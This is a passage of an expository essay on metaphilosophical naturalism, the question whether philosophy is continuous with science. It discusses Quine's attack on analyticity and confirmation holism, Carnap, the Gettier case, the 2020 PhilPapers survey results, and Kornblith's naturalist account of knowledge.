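# Metaphilosophical naturalism: is philosophy continuous with science?

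## What naturalists claim about philosophy, and the terms of the dispute

Metaphilosophy is the part of philosophy that asks what philosophy is and how to do it. Metaphilosophical naturalism is the view that philosophy is continuous with empirical science in its aims and methods. On this view, a philosopher who asks what causation is, or what it takes to know something, does the same kind of work as a physicist or a psychologist. Her questions are more general, but her answers must fit the same evidence. Opponents reply that philosophy has its own methods, chiefly reflection, argument and imagined cases, and that these can yield knowledge without empirical research. The view that philosophy needs methods or abilities different in kind from those of the sciences is called exceptionalism.

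For much of philosophy's history, exceptionalism was the normal view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism*, metaphysics (the study of what reality is like in general) and epistemology (the theory of knowledge) often jointly served as "first philosophy", an inquiry that came before the sciences and laid the ground for them. Descartes, the purest case, held that the rules for accepting beliefs must rest on reason alone, because rules drawn from experience would be open to the same doubts they were supposed to answer. Modern naturalists broadly side with Hume, who instead explained belief by habits of association and so made epistemology part of an empirical science of human nature.

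### What exists, and how to find out

"Naturalism" is a slippery word, partly because most philosophers like to apply it to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) separates an ontological component from a methodological one. Ontological naturalism is a claim about what there is: nothing exists beyond the natural world, so there are no gods, immaterial souls or Platonic forms. Methodological naturalism is a claim about how to investigate, and gives the scientific method some general authority, in philosophy as elsewhere. Metaphilosophical naturalism is this claim about method, and the question whether philosophy is continuous with science concerns it alone. (Philosophers of religion use "methodological naturalism" for something else again, the thesis that scientists can do their work without taking any view on religion.)

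A philosopher can hold either claim without the other. Followers of the "Canberra Plan", a programme led by Frank Jackson and David Chalmers and inspired by David Lewis, first analyse everyday concepts such as free will or belief, and then ask what in the world, perhaps something purely physical, could satisfy them. A philosopher who follows this plan can conclude that everything is physical without regarding the first step, the analysis of concepts, as scientific.

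Conversely, taking one's method from science does not commit one to a fixed list of what exists. Early Newtonian physicists counted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism, so someone in 1700 who let science decide the matter could reasonably have believed that minds are distinct from matter and move bodies. By the middle of the twentieth century, someone using the same method would have found this much harder to believe, because physiologists studying nerve cells had found no effects that ordinary physical forces could not explain.

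### Four grades of the claim about method

Even the claim about method varies in strength. Tsou, in *Philosophical Naturalism and Empirical Approaches to Philosophy*, distinguishes three commitments: science should constrain philosophy, empirical findings should drive philosophical theorizing, and philosophy is continuous with science. Some naturalists go further and would have science take over part of philosophy's work. We can call these four grades, in order, constraint, use, continuity and replacement.

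Constraint is the weakest claim, requiring only that philosophical theories not contradict what science has found. Leibniz provides an early example. In seventeenth-century mechanical physics, bodies act on one another only by impact, and Leibniz saw that this meant Descartes' non-material mind could not move a material body. He replaced that kind of interaction with a "pre-established harmony", in which mind and body stay coordinated without influencing each other, which physics did not require. Constraint rules out some answers but does not restrict how philosophers reach the others. Tsou calls it a platitude among many analytic philosophers, which seems right.

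Use is the stronger claim that philosophers should build their theories with scientific results. Phil Dowe, for instance, derives an account of causation from the laws of physics that govern the conservation of quantities such as energy and momentum. Jesse Prinz draws on psychology, anthropology and psychiatry to argue that moral judgments are culturally conditioned emotional responses, and uses this to defend moral relativism. A philosopher can do all this and still think that philosophy has a separate method for other parts of the work, as followers of the Canberra Plan do when they turn to physics at their second stage. Use therefore ranks below continuity here. Tsou lists it after continuity because his version makes the stronger claim that science provides the most promising route to sound philosophical theories.

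The central claim in the debate is that philosophy is continuous with science, differing from it in degree of generality and not in kind of method or evidence. Scientists study viruses, electrons or stars. Philosophers study causation, time, properties and objects that persist through change, which are categories that structure our thinking about everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophical questions also tend to involve a theoretical tangle, in which several plausible lines of thought lead to conflicting conclusions and philosophers have to work out which premise is at fault. New observations rarely help, because philosophers usually have all the data they could want but don't know how best to accommodate them. Defenders of continuity can thus grant that philosophers seldom run experiments, but they insist that the success of a theory produced by untangling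 old assumptions still depends on how well it fits the total evidence.

Replacement is the most radical grade, the view that some philosophical projects should give way to scientific ones. The usual example is from epistemology, where the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed, at some points in his career, to drop the traditional attempt to justify our beliefs and to study instead, as psychologists do, how people get from sensory stimulation to theories. Alvin Goldman, also a naturalist, keeps the question of what makes a belief justified but gives a causal answer, roughly that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the label "replacement" for theories like Quine's, which abandon the question of justification altogether.

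These distinctions matter because an argument for one grade of naturalism often does not support the next. The success of physics is a good reason not to contradict physics, but it does not show that the theory of knowledge has the same method as physics, let alone that psychologists should take over the subject.

### The armchair method and the Gettier case

An exact statement of the continuity thesis requires two distinctions. A claim is *a priori* if its justification is independent of experience, and *a posteriori* if it is not. A claim is *analytic* if it is true in virtue of meaning alone, as with "all bachelors are unmarried", and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on how the world is, as with "some bachelors are unhappy". In these terms, the Stanford Encyclopedia defines methodological naturalism as the view that philosophy and science both seek synthetic knowledge of the natural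 world through a posteriori investigation.

The obvious objection is that philosophers do not appear to work like this. Much of their work looks like conceptual analysis, the attempt to state the conditions under which a concept applies. A typical analysis has the form "someone knows that *p* if and only if…", followed by a list of conditions. Philosophers can challenge it by describing a case where the concept applies but a condition fails, which shows that the condition is not necessary, or a case where all the conditions hold but the concept does not apply, which shows that they are not sufficient.

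The best-known attack of the second kind concerns the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a person knows that *p* if and only if three things hold:

1. *p* is true;
2. the person believes that *p*;
3. the person is justified in believing that *p*.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket.

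Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to, yet it seems clear that he does not know it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge* explains that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith bases it on a count of the coins in Jones's. The case assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, since Smith is wrong about who will get the job, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person sees to follow from it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions and agrees that Smith lacks knowledge has to give up the claim that truth, belief and justification are sufficient for knowledge. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) describes Gettier's other example as similar in structure.

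Gettier's argument is an example of the armchair method. He described a situation and relied on his readers to judge it as he did, and he collected no data. Philosophers call such a judgment an intuition, meaning that it seems right without being inferred from a theory. (Researchers have since tested experimentally whether people in general share the intuition about Smith.) On the traditional reading, the intuition reveals something about the concept of knowledge that every competent user of the word already grasps. The intuition is then a priori, and the conclusion it supports is analytic. If most philosophy proceeds this way, the continuity thesis is false.

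Naturalists can resist in three ways. They can deny that intuitions are so central to philosophy. They can accept that intuitions are central but deny that they are a priori, arguing that they are shaped by a lifetime of encountering people who know things and people who merely guess right. Or they can deny that the intuitions are analytic, and treat them as expressing substantive assumptions about what knowledge is, which might be mistaken.

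The exceptionalist also has trouble saying what her intuitions can teach us. If they are analytic, it is hard to see how they tell us about anything except our own definitions. If they are synthetic and a priori, she has to explain how anyone can learn about the world without observing it. Philosophers before the eighteenth century could answer that God had given us this power, but few would say that now. Our biological or cultural past might have equipped us with reliable beliefs of this kind, but she would need a further argument to show that the intuitions philosophers rely on are among them.

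Some philosophers who count philosophy as a science still defend armchair methods, so continuity with science need not mean experiment. Timothy Williamson, for example, calls philosophy a science but defends its reliance on intuitive judgments about cases. He denies that these judgments fall neatly on either side of the a priori/a posteriori line, and holds that philosophical training weeds out the mistaken ones.

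### Dewey, Nagel and Carnap

The current philosophical use of the word "naturalism" goes back to debates in America in the first half of the twentieth century. John Dewey, Ernest Nagel, Sidney Hook and Roy Wood Sellars called themselves naturalists and wanted to bring philosophy closer to science. They combined the claim that nothing is supernatural with the claim that the scientific method is the right way to investigate everything, including what they called the "human spirit". Dewey is the most important of them for the claim about method. Tsou counts him among the earliest advocates of continuity because he rejected Descartes' ideal of absolutely certain knowledge and asked philosophers to accept, as scientists already do, that any result may need correction.

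Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the logical positivist movement, admired science at least as much as Dewey did but drew the boundary between science and philosophy quite differently. He proposed a division of labour in which scientists find the facts and philosophers study the language in which scientists state them. Even facts about science belong to science. Psychologists study how researchers observe and form theories, and sociologists study the economic and cultural conditions of their work. That leaves philosophers the logical analysis of scientific concepts, statements, proofs and theories.

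Carnap treated many traditional philosophical problems as problems about language rather than reality. In an example from a review of Carnap in VQR, an American literary quarterly, a traditional philosopher might say that it is an impossible state of affairs for A to be taller than B and B taller than A, while Carnap would say that the sentence "A is taller than B, and B is taller than A" is contradictory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap (1891—1970)*, he thought that many of the old problems were pseudo-problems arising from the misuse of language, and that some of these dissolve once we see that they concern a choice between linguistic frameworks and not a matter of fact. Kienzler (2012), in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, argues that this outlook changed remarkably little over Carnap's career, and that from 1927 he readily adopted Wittgenstein's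 suggestion that philosophy is an activity of clarification and not a theory.

Philosophers can support science and still deny that philosophy is continuous with it, as Carnap did. He fully accepted that science constrains philosophy and wanted to rid philosophy of traditional metaphysics, but he gave philosophers a separate task and a separate, logical method for carrying it out. This separation depends on a sharp distinction between truths of language and truths of fact, which Quine later attacked.

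### What philosophers report believing

In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. They invited 7,685 people, and 23 per cent (1,785) completed the survey. One question read "Metaphilosophy: naturalism or non-naturalism?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 50 per cent of the 1,549 who answered accepted or leaned towards naturalism, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-naturalism, and about a fifth gave some other answer.

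Another question read "Philosophical methods (which methods are the most useful/important?)". Respondents could accept or reject each of seven options separately. The question received 1,733 answers.

| Method | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | 71% | 12% |
| Empirical philosophy | 60% | 14% |
| Formal philosophy | 56% | 13% |
| Intuition-based philosophy | 49% | 29% |
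| Linguistic philosophy | 46% | 22% |
| Conceptual engineering | 39% | 21% |
| Experimental philosophy | 33% | 36% |

(Conceptual engineering is the attempt to improve our concepts instead of merely describing them. Experimental philosophy uses the methods of psychology, often questionnaires, to study philosophical judgments.)

The 50 per cent is not a reliable measure of support for the continuity thesis, because "naturalism" has no single standard interpretation, as Bourget and Chalmers concede in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, their notes on the first survey in 2009. They expected the tag "metaphilosophy" to push respondents, though probably not all of them, towards reading it as a claim about method, and thought that the word most often labels a broad camp. In *Editors' thoughts*, they call the question on philosophical methods perhaps the most controversial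 one in the 2020 survey, and suggest that "empirical" and "formal" philosophy may have been too broad to include.

The other answers suggest that many of these naturalists hold a fairly mild view. The percentages work out to about 777 respondents who favored naturalism, about 323 who denied that there is a priori knowledge, and about 201 who opposed conceptual analysis. Even if all 323 were naturalists, more than half of the naturalists did not deny a priori knowledge. Similarly, roughly three-quarters or more did not reject conceptual analysis. This suggests that replacement has little support among them. A naturalist can consistently allow a priori knowledge in mathematics and logic while holding that philosophy is answerable to experience, and can value analysis as a way of exposing hidden assumptions.

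The most famous result of conceptual analysis has also failed to produce agreement on what knowledge is. Of the 1,025 philosophers who answered a question about this, 24 per cent still favoured justified true belief, 32 per cent preferred some other analysis, and 31 per cent thought knowledge has no analysis.

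## Quine: no knowledge is exempt from revision by experience

Carnap assigned truths of language to philosophers and truths of fact to scientists. Scott Soames explains in *The Place of Quine* (2023) why Carnap saw analytic truths as the natural subject matter of philosophy. Carnap reasoned that a truth we can know without evidence from experience cannot rule out any way the world might be, so it must be analytic, or true by meaning alone. Logic, mathematics and correct philosophical analyses would then all be analytic, and philosophers could establish them without studying the world.

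Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, denied that anyone had marked off such a class of truths. His two "dogmas" are beliefs he found in Carnap and other empiricists. One is that analytic and synthetic truths are fundamentally different. The other, reductionism, is that every meaningful statement is equivalent to some statement about immediate experience.

### A circle of definitions

Quine does not at first dispute the truths of logic. "No unmarried man is married" stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married", as long as words like "no" and "un-" keep their meaning. He is concerned with statements like "no bachelor is married". We can turn this one into a logical truth by replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man", because the two expressions are synonyms. An account of analyticity therefore needs an account of synonymy, and Quine examines several.

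A dictionary definition cannot be what makes "bachelor" and "unmarried man" synonymous, because the lexicographer who writes it is reporting that people already use the expressions as synonyms. Quine allows that a definition does create synonymy when someone introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation, but few words entered the language that way.

Quine also rejects the proposal that two expressions are synonyms if we can swap them in any sentence without making a true sentence false. He argues that the result of this test depends on which sentences the language contains. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then pass the test in a language without words like "necessarily", although they differ in meaning. They would fail if we added "necessarily" to the language, since it is not necessary that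 creatures with hearts have kidneys. But the empiricists Quine is addressing explain necessity as analyticity, so we would already have to understand "analytic" to apply the test.

Carnap preferred to work with artificial languages, whose explicit rules can specify which sentences are analytic. Quine answers that such a rule picks out certain sentences of one language without explaining what it means for a sentence to be analytic, since anyone could list some sentences and give the list any label.

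This part of the argument is weaker than its fame suggests. Many concepts are hard to define except in terms of one another, and we don't usually conclude that they are empty. Quine's case becomes much stronger when his attack on reductionism gives him another explanation of why some statements seem to be true whatever happens.

### Neptune, Vulcan and failed predictions

The verification theory of meaning offered empiricists a possible way out of the circle. It says that the meaning of a statement is the method by which we would confirm or disconfirm it. Two statements are then synonymous if the same experiences would count for and against both, and a statement is analytic if it is confirmed no matter what. This works only if each statement has its own set of confirming and disconfirming experiences. Quine denies that and defends confirmation holism, the view that experience tests bodies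 of theory together, not single statements. He later credited the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had argued for it in 1906.

The logic is simple. A theory *T* seldom yields a prediction *O* by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions *A* about instruments, starting conditions and so on:

(*T* and *A*) implies *O*.

If observers find that *O* is false, then *T* and *A* are not both true, but *T* may still be true. As Quine (1969) put it in *Epistemology Naturalized*, the failure shows that at least one statement in the block is false but not which one.

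Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Here *T* was Newton's theory of motion and gravity, and *A* included the assumption that no unknown body was pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept *T* and gave up *A*. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

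In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar anomaly for Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and it moves about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts, even after allowing for the pull of the other planets. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but no sighting was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, so this time the error was in *T*.

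In 1859 no one could have known by logic alone that Mercury's case differed from that of Uranus. Looking for another planet was sensible, since that had worked for Uranus, and it took further searches and a better theory of gravity to settle the matter. Holism therefore allows that some choices are better than others. Quine holds that we rightly prefer changes that disturb our existing beliefs as little as possible and leave the whole theory simple.

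These cases support only a fairly modest holism, on which we test physical theories together with assumptions about planets and telescopes. In 1951 Quine made the much stronger claim that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. That seems too strong, since nobody puzzling over Mercury had any reason to reconsider anatomy. By 1969 he was writing of substantial masses of theory instead, and Keil (2003), in *Science Itself Teaches*, cites a 1997 remark in which Quine blamed his own essay for "excessive holism". The larger issue is whether logic and mathematics are part of the theory we test against experience.

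### Revising logic

A scientist who derives *O* from *T* and *A* relies on logic and usually on mathematics. Quine concluded that we could change statements of logic and mathematics too when a prediction fails. He compared our knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" lies near the edge, because we can easily imagine experiences that would lead us to give up that statement and little else. The laws of logic lie near the centre. No particular experience bears on them directly, and giving one up would force changes almost everywhere. Quine's rival explanation of their apparent certainty is that we protect them because changing them would disrupt so many of our other beliefs. On this explanation, we need not suppose that they are true in some special way.

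From this he concluded that we can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough elsewhere, for instance by claiming to have hallucinated. He also concluded that no statement is immune to revision. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, "*p* or not *p*". He saw no difference in principle between this and the shift from Newton to Einstein.

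A more detailed proposal concerned the distributive law of classical logic, which makes these two forms equivalent:

- *p* and (*q* or *r*)
- (*p* and *q*) or (*p* and *r*)

In 1936 the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann described a "quantum logic" in which the distributive law fails. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either up or down. Let *p* be "the spin along the x-axis is up", *q* "the spin along the z-axis is up", and *r* "the spin along the z-axis is down". Physicists represent spin states as directions in an abstract two-dimensional space, and quantum logic assigns each statement a line through the origin of that space. Combining two statements with "and" gives whatever their lines have in common, while combining them with "or" gives the smallest space that contains both lines.

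The lines for *q* and *r* together span the whole space, so "*q* or *r*" holds of every electron, and "*p* and (*q* or *r*)" reduces to *p*. But the line for *p* meets each of the other two lines only at the origin, which represents no state. So "(*p* and *q*) or (*p* and *r*)" holds of no electron, and the two forms are not equivalent.

In *Is Logic Empirical?* (1968), Hilary Putnam argued that we should accept quantum logic as the correct logic, just as physicists had accepted a non-Euclidean geometry for the sake of general relativity. He hoped that it would remove the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. Few people agreed, and Putnam later abandoned the idea. Physicists still reason about quantum mechanics with classical logic and accommodate its oddities in other ways. Quantum logic shows that someone can seriously propose changing logic for empirical reasons, but the proposal has not yet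 succeeded the way Einstein's theory of gravity did.

### Changing one's mind or changing the subject

In 1956 two Oxford philosophers, Grice and Strawson, defended the distinction Quine had attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates their main arguments with two remarks about a neighbour's three-year-old child. If someone tells us the child understands Russell's theory of types, a piece of advanced logic, we won't believe it, but we know what it would mean for it to be true, and a remarkable enough child could convince us. If someone tells us the child is an adult, we don't know what they mean. If they insist they are speaking literally, we conclude that they are using "adult" in an unusual sense.

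The same contrast applies to changes of belief. Sometimes we discover that an old belief is false, and sometimes we keep the old words but change their meaning. A defender of analyticity can therefore agree with Quine that we might come to reject any sentence, but add that we could reject some sentences only by changing what they mean. Keil points out that a later change of meaning does not show that the sentence was never analytic. He reports that Quine eventually conceded that being analytic is not the same as being incorrigible.

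Grice and Strawson considered the reply, on Quine's behalf, that people respond to a real difference between the two remarks but are wrong about what it is. Quine's later work suggests what the difference might be. In 1969 he observed that all fluent speakers would accept a simple sentence that is true by meaning alone. But they would also accept "there have been black dogs", which nobody calls analytic. He doubted that any objective line separates what words mean from what everyone in a community happens to believe.

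Grice and Strawson seem right that there is some distinction here, since the claim that a three-year-old is an adult does not strike us as merely very improbable. But Carnap needed a distinction that would sort the statements philosophers argue about, and the clear cases are mostly trivial. Quine could not decide whether "everything green is extended" is analytic, and it is surely at least as hard to decide whether a proposed definition of knowledge or causation is.

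Quine gave his critics some help in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), where he argued that a person who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. If someone accepts sentences of the form "*p* and not *p*", the best explanation is that he means something different by "not" than we do. According to *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (2020), many readers took this as backsliding, because it makes the laws of logic look true by virtue of meaning after all. The same argument applies to quantum logic, where "*q* or *r*" can be true of an electron although neither *q* nor *r* is. One could reasonably say that Birkhoff and von Neumann introduced a new connective and left the old "or", with its distributive law, untouched.

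Quine added that changing the subject need not be a mistake, since we might have good reasons to stop using the old connectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* says he rarely changed his mind outright, which favours reading the 1970 remark as a clarification. Even so, the remark weakens the comparison he drew in 1951. Einstein's theory implies that Newton's was wrong about gravity, but someone who merely gives up the old "or" need not think that people who used it said anything false.

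### Using logic to revise logic

The argument for holism needs logic to derive *O* from *T* and *A*, and again to conclude from the failure of *O* that *T* and *A* are not both true. If every logical law were open to revision at once, we could not tell whether the failed prediction conflicts with our theory, or which changes would remove the conflict.

Quine can answer that we revise logic one piece at a time. Intuitionists, a school in the philosophy of mathematics, reject the law of excluded middle but keep many other classical rules, and can use these shared rules to argue with their opponents. This answers the objection for any single disputed law, but it doesn't show that we could replace all the laws, even gradually.

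Saul Kripke raised a more specific difficulty in lectures in the 1970s, and Romina Padró, who named it the adoption problem, developed it in a 2015 dissertation. Suppose someone has never drawn a conclusion about a particular case from a general statement. She accepts that all ravens are black and that the bird in the box is a raven, but she doesn't infer that the bird is black. To supply the missing rule, we tell her that every general statement implies each of its instances, and she believes us. But this is itself a general statement, and to apply it to the statement about ravens she would have to make the kind of inference she doesn't make.

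So nobody can acquire this rule just by accepting a statement. That is a problem for the picture in *Two Dogmas*, where the laws of logic are simply more statements in the system. Quine himself had used a similar argument in 1936 against the view that logic is true by convention. He argued that we would need logic to derive particular truths from general conventions.

The difficulty applies more to acquiring a rule than to giving one up. A person who already uses the distributive law can stop using it without first learning another rule. And if people must have some rules of inference before they can weigh evidence, physicists need them as much as philosophers do. Such rules would be an exception to Quine's claim that everything is revisable, but they would not give philosophers their own method for finding out what causation or knowledge is.

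### Ontology and the breadth of categories

If Quine is right that analyticity cannot mark off a separate body of knowledge, philosophers lose the subject matter that Carnap reserved for them. The consequences are clearest in ontology, the study of what exists. Carnap held that whether centaurs exist is a question of fact, but that whether mathematical classes exist is a practical question about which language to adopt. Quine agreed that we should accept classes if doing so gives us a convenient scheme for science, but he thought that we accept scientific hypotheses for the same kind of reason, so that the two questions differ only in degree.

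In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine wrote that "only breadth of categories" separates the philosopher's interest in what exists from the scientist's (quoted in Keil). Once we accept that there are physical objects, zoologists can decide whether there are wombats or unicorns. Philosophers ask whether to accept physical objects, or classes, at all. In answering, they can still appeal to the needs of science, for example by arguing that physics requires numbers.

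Keil objects that "what is there?" covers two different questions. We can find out whether there are brick houses on Elm Street by looking. We can't look for numbers, so to decide whether they exist we have to justify including a whole category in our account of the world. Calling this a difference of degree doesn't make it smaller. Keil is right that the questions differ, but the difference doesn't neatly separate science from philosophy. When physicists first accepted fields as real, for instance, they couldn't simply look for them either, and relied largely on what the assumption could explain.

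### Epistemology as a chapter of psychology

Quine applied the same outlook to the theory of knowledge. He divided the traditional empiricist project into two tasks. The first was to prove our beliefs about nature from sense experience. Hume had already shown that this is hopeless, since even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed. The second was to translate statements about physical objects into statements about sense experience, using logic and set theory.

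Carnap came closest to completing the translation in a 1928 book, but he ran into trouble assigning the colours we see to points in physical space. As Sander Verhaegh explains in *Quine's Argument from Despair*, we can tell whether a single experience of red is a hallucination only by seeing how it fits with the rest of our experience. Carnap could therefore give only guidelines for assigning all the colours together, and had no way to translate "there is red at this point" by itself. The underlying reason is that most statements about the world have no consequences for experience when taken by themselves, a thesis known as confirmation holism.

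For Quine, these two failures were a reason to turn to psychology instead. A human being receives a small input, such as patterns of light on the retina, and over time produces a rich description of a three-dimensional world and its history. Psychologists can investigate how the one leads to the other, and in doing so they can show how theories go beyond the evidence for them. Epistemology then becomes a chapter of psychology. (Critics object that this is circular, or that it ignores how we ought to reason, although Bredo Johnsen notes in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* that Quine himself never stopped asking such normative questions.)

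Quine's favorite image for this situation came from Otto Neurath, who, like Carnap, belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of logical positivists. We are like sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while they stand on others. A first philosophy would be the dry dock, a place outside science from which to inspect and repair all of it, and Quine denies that there is one.

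If Quine rejected first philosophy only because past attempts to find one had failed, his argument would be weak. An opponent could give up the search for certainty and settle for a "moderate first philosophy", which requires only that our basic beliefs have some initial credibility independently of science. In *Quine's Argument from Despair*, Verhaegh finds a stronger argument in Quine's other writings. The traditional project assumes that we can describe pure sense experience in a language independent of our theories of the world, and Quine thinks no such language is possible. The moderate version fails too if it relies on the same assumption. But Verhaegh claims this strength only for Quine's case against first philosophy, not for his positive account of what should replace it.

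### How scientific is Quine's own philosophy?

Haug (2018), in *Naturalistic metaphysics at sea*, observes that rejecting a philosophy prior to science is not enough to make philosophy continuous with science. Carnap also rejected such a philosophy, but he kept the two subjects apart. To establish continuity, Quine also needs the positive claim that philosophers investigate the world by the same methods as scientists.

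Keil tests this claim against Quine's own work and finds that it relies surprisingly little on science. Quine often wrote that we learn from science itself that all our information about the world comes through our sensory surfaces. Keil asks which science discovered this. Scientists can fail to find evidence of telepathy, but no experiment can establish what should count as evidence. Quine also claimed that physics itself had replaced physical objects with sets of coordinates. His argument was that the region of space and time an object occupies is enough to identify it, so we don't need to list objects as well as regions. This is an argument from economy, and no result in physics settles it. Quine cited Darwin to explain why our expectations about nature so often turn out right, but Keil thinks that even there the central argument did not depend on biology. Quine also recommended psychology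 to epistemologists, but he mostly speculated about what psychologists might find.

Part of the trouble is that Quine used "science" so broadly that it covered our whole theory of the world, including common sense and philosophy. In that sense philosophy is continuous with science almost by definition. Quine also had a narrower account, on which science is distinguished by its testable predictions, but clarifying a concept yields none by itself. Keil suggests that philosophy is more like mathematics, which helps to connect the parts of science without adding any tests of its own. By 1995 Quine accepted that no mathematical sentence has empirical content, even when scientists use it to derive predictions.

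A defender of continuity can reply that theoretical physicists also argue from simplicity and economy, and that nobody expects a separate experiment to test each step of their reasoning. This fairly answers the charge that Quine's arguments are unscientific. But physicists usually hope that observations will eventually favour one theory over its rivals, and it is hard to name an observation that would have led Quine to take objects back into his ontology. Of the four grades of naturalism, Quine argued for continuity and sometimes for replacement, while most of his own work shows constraint and occasional use of scientific results.

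## Kornblith and Papineau: philosophy studies the world, not our concepts

Quine left naturalists with a claim about method but few examples of how to apply it. Hilary Kornblith and David Papineau have since tried to supply such examples. Both think that philosophers should study knowledge or the mind directly, rather than our concepts of them. They differ over how much this requires philosophers to change. In *Aspirational Naturalism*, McLeod (2017) distinguishes "reformist" naturalists, who want to make philosophers' methods more scientific, from "vindicatory" naturalists, who think the existing methods are scientific enough. Kornblith leans towards reform, while Papineau keeps most armchair methods but gives a new account of what they are for.

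### The track record of science

In *Naturalism and the Intellectual Legitimacy of Philosophy*, Kornblith starts by contrasting the histories of science and philosophy. For the last few hundred years, scientific theories have tended to predict more, and more accurately, than the theories they replaced. He considers this record the best reason for thinking that current theories are at least roughly true. Philosophers have no such record. They still disagree, for example, about whether free will is compatible with determinism and whether right and wrong depend only on consequences. Each side has refined its theory, but neither dispute is close to resolution. A philosopher therefore has little reason to believe that the theory she favours is true.

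Some philosophers think their subject has progressed. Kornblith replies that they tell many different stories of progress, which typically end with the storyteller's own work. He admits that his own ends with the triumph of naturalism. Physicists, by contrast, don't have rival histories of physics that lead to radically different theories.

His remedy is to start from a well-established scientific theory and work out what it presupposes or implies. In 1975, for instance, Jerry Fodor started from psychologists' explanations of thinking as a kind of computation. He argued that computation requires mental representations, and that these require a medium with the structure of a language, a "language of thought". If the psychology is well supported and Fodor is right about what it presupposes, the evidence for the psychology is also evidence for the language of thought.

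Much depends on that second condition. Philosophers can disagree about what a science presupposes just as stubbornly as they disagree about free will. Kornblith doesn't claim that Fodor was right, and his long list of philosophers who argue this way shows that the strategy is popular, not that it has led them to agree. If they keep disagreeing, his own argument from track record will count against them too.

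Critics also object that Kornblith's strategy makes philosophical conclusions depend on theories that scientists may later give up. Kornblith answers that it makes them depend on the facts, and that conclusions as secure as our best science would be a great improvement. This is a good answer where the science is settled. But his argument supports using scientific results in philosophy more directly than it supports full continuity between philosophy and science. He allows that other strategies might work, although he knows of none, and he leaves open how much of philosophy his own can cover.

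### Knowledge as a natural kind

Kornblith's main example is knowledge, which he regards as a natural kind. A natural kind is a category, such as gold or water, whose members share an underlying nature that explains their more obvious properties. People could recognise gold by its colour and softness long before they knew about atoms. Chemists found out what gold is by examining samples, without needing to analyse the everyday concept first.

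In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) compares a philosopher's intuitions to a rock collector's first judgments about which stones belong together. The collector needs these judgments to get started, but they depend on what she already believes, for instance that hardness matters and size doesn't. She will revise them as she learns more. Kornblith thinks that intuitions about knowledge are empirical judgments of the same sort, and that philosophers agree on them because they share background beliefs.

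One of Kornblith's examples is an intuition about knowledge that has changed. Descartes believed that knowledge requires certainty because he thought lasting scientific results would need an absolute guarantee. Scientists went on to achieve lasting results without one, and almost everyone now finds it obvious that we can know things without being certain of them. Kornblith attributes this insight to the success of science rather than to reflection on the concept of knowledge.

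He turns to cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds and behaviour. The piping plover, a small bird that nests on open beaches, illustrates his argument. When a fox comes near, a parent may lead it away from the nest by pretending to have a broken wing. To explain why a plover moved in a particular direction, we need only mention what it believed about the fox, since a false belief would have had the same effect. But to explain how plovers have survived by behaving this way, we have to add that their beliefs about foxes are usually true because their senses and brains reliably produce true beliefs in the places where they live.

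Kornblith argues that our best theories of animal behaviour rely on the category of reliably produced true belief, and that this category is what we call knowledge. His account closely resembles Alvin Goldman's, but Goldman arrived at his by analysing the everyday concept of knowledge. Kornblith thinks that "knowledge" referred to reliably produced true belief before anyone studied animal minds, just as "water" referred to H<sub>2</sub>O before anyone knew its chemical composition.

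This account seems to imply, awkwardly, that Smith in Gettier's case knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith trusts the company's president, counts some coins and draws a valid inference, which are all fairly reliable ways of forming beliefs, and his conclusion is true. Kornblith could add a condition to exclude the case, but he would need to justify it from ethology, not just from our intuition about Smith. Or he could reject the intuition, since he holds that untutored judgments carry little weight once a good theory is available, though many epistemologists would sooner reject his theory.

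### Has Kornblith changed the subject?

Frank Jackson argues that intuitions about possible cases reveal which properties are central to a subject, and that anyone who abandons those properties is no longer discussing it. Kornblith replies that a word can keep its reference even when people change their minds about what is central. He relies on the causal theory of reference, according to which words refer to things through our causal and historical connections with them, not through our descriptions of them.

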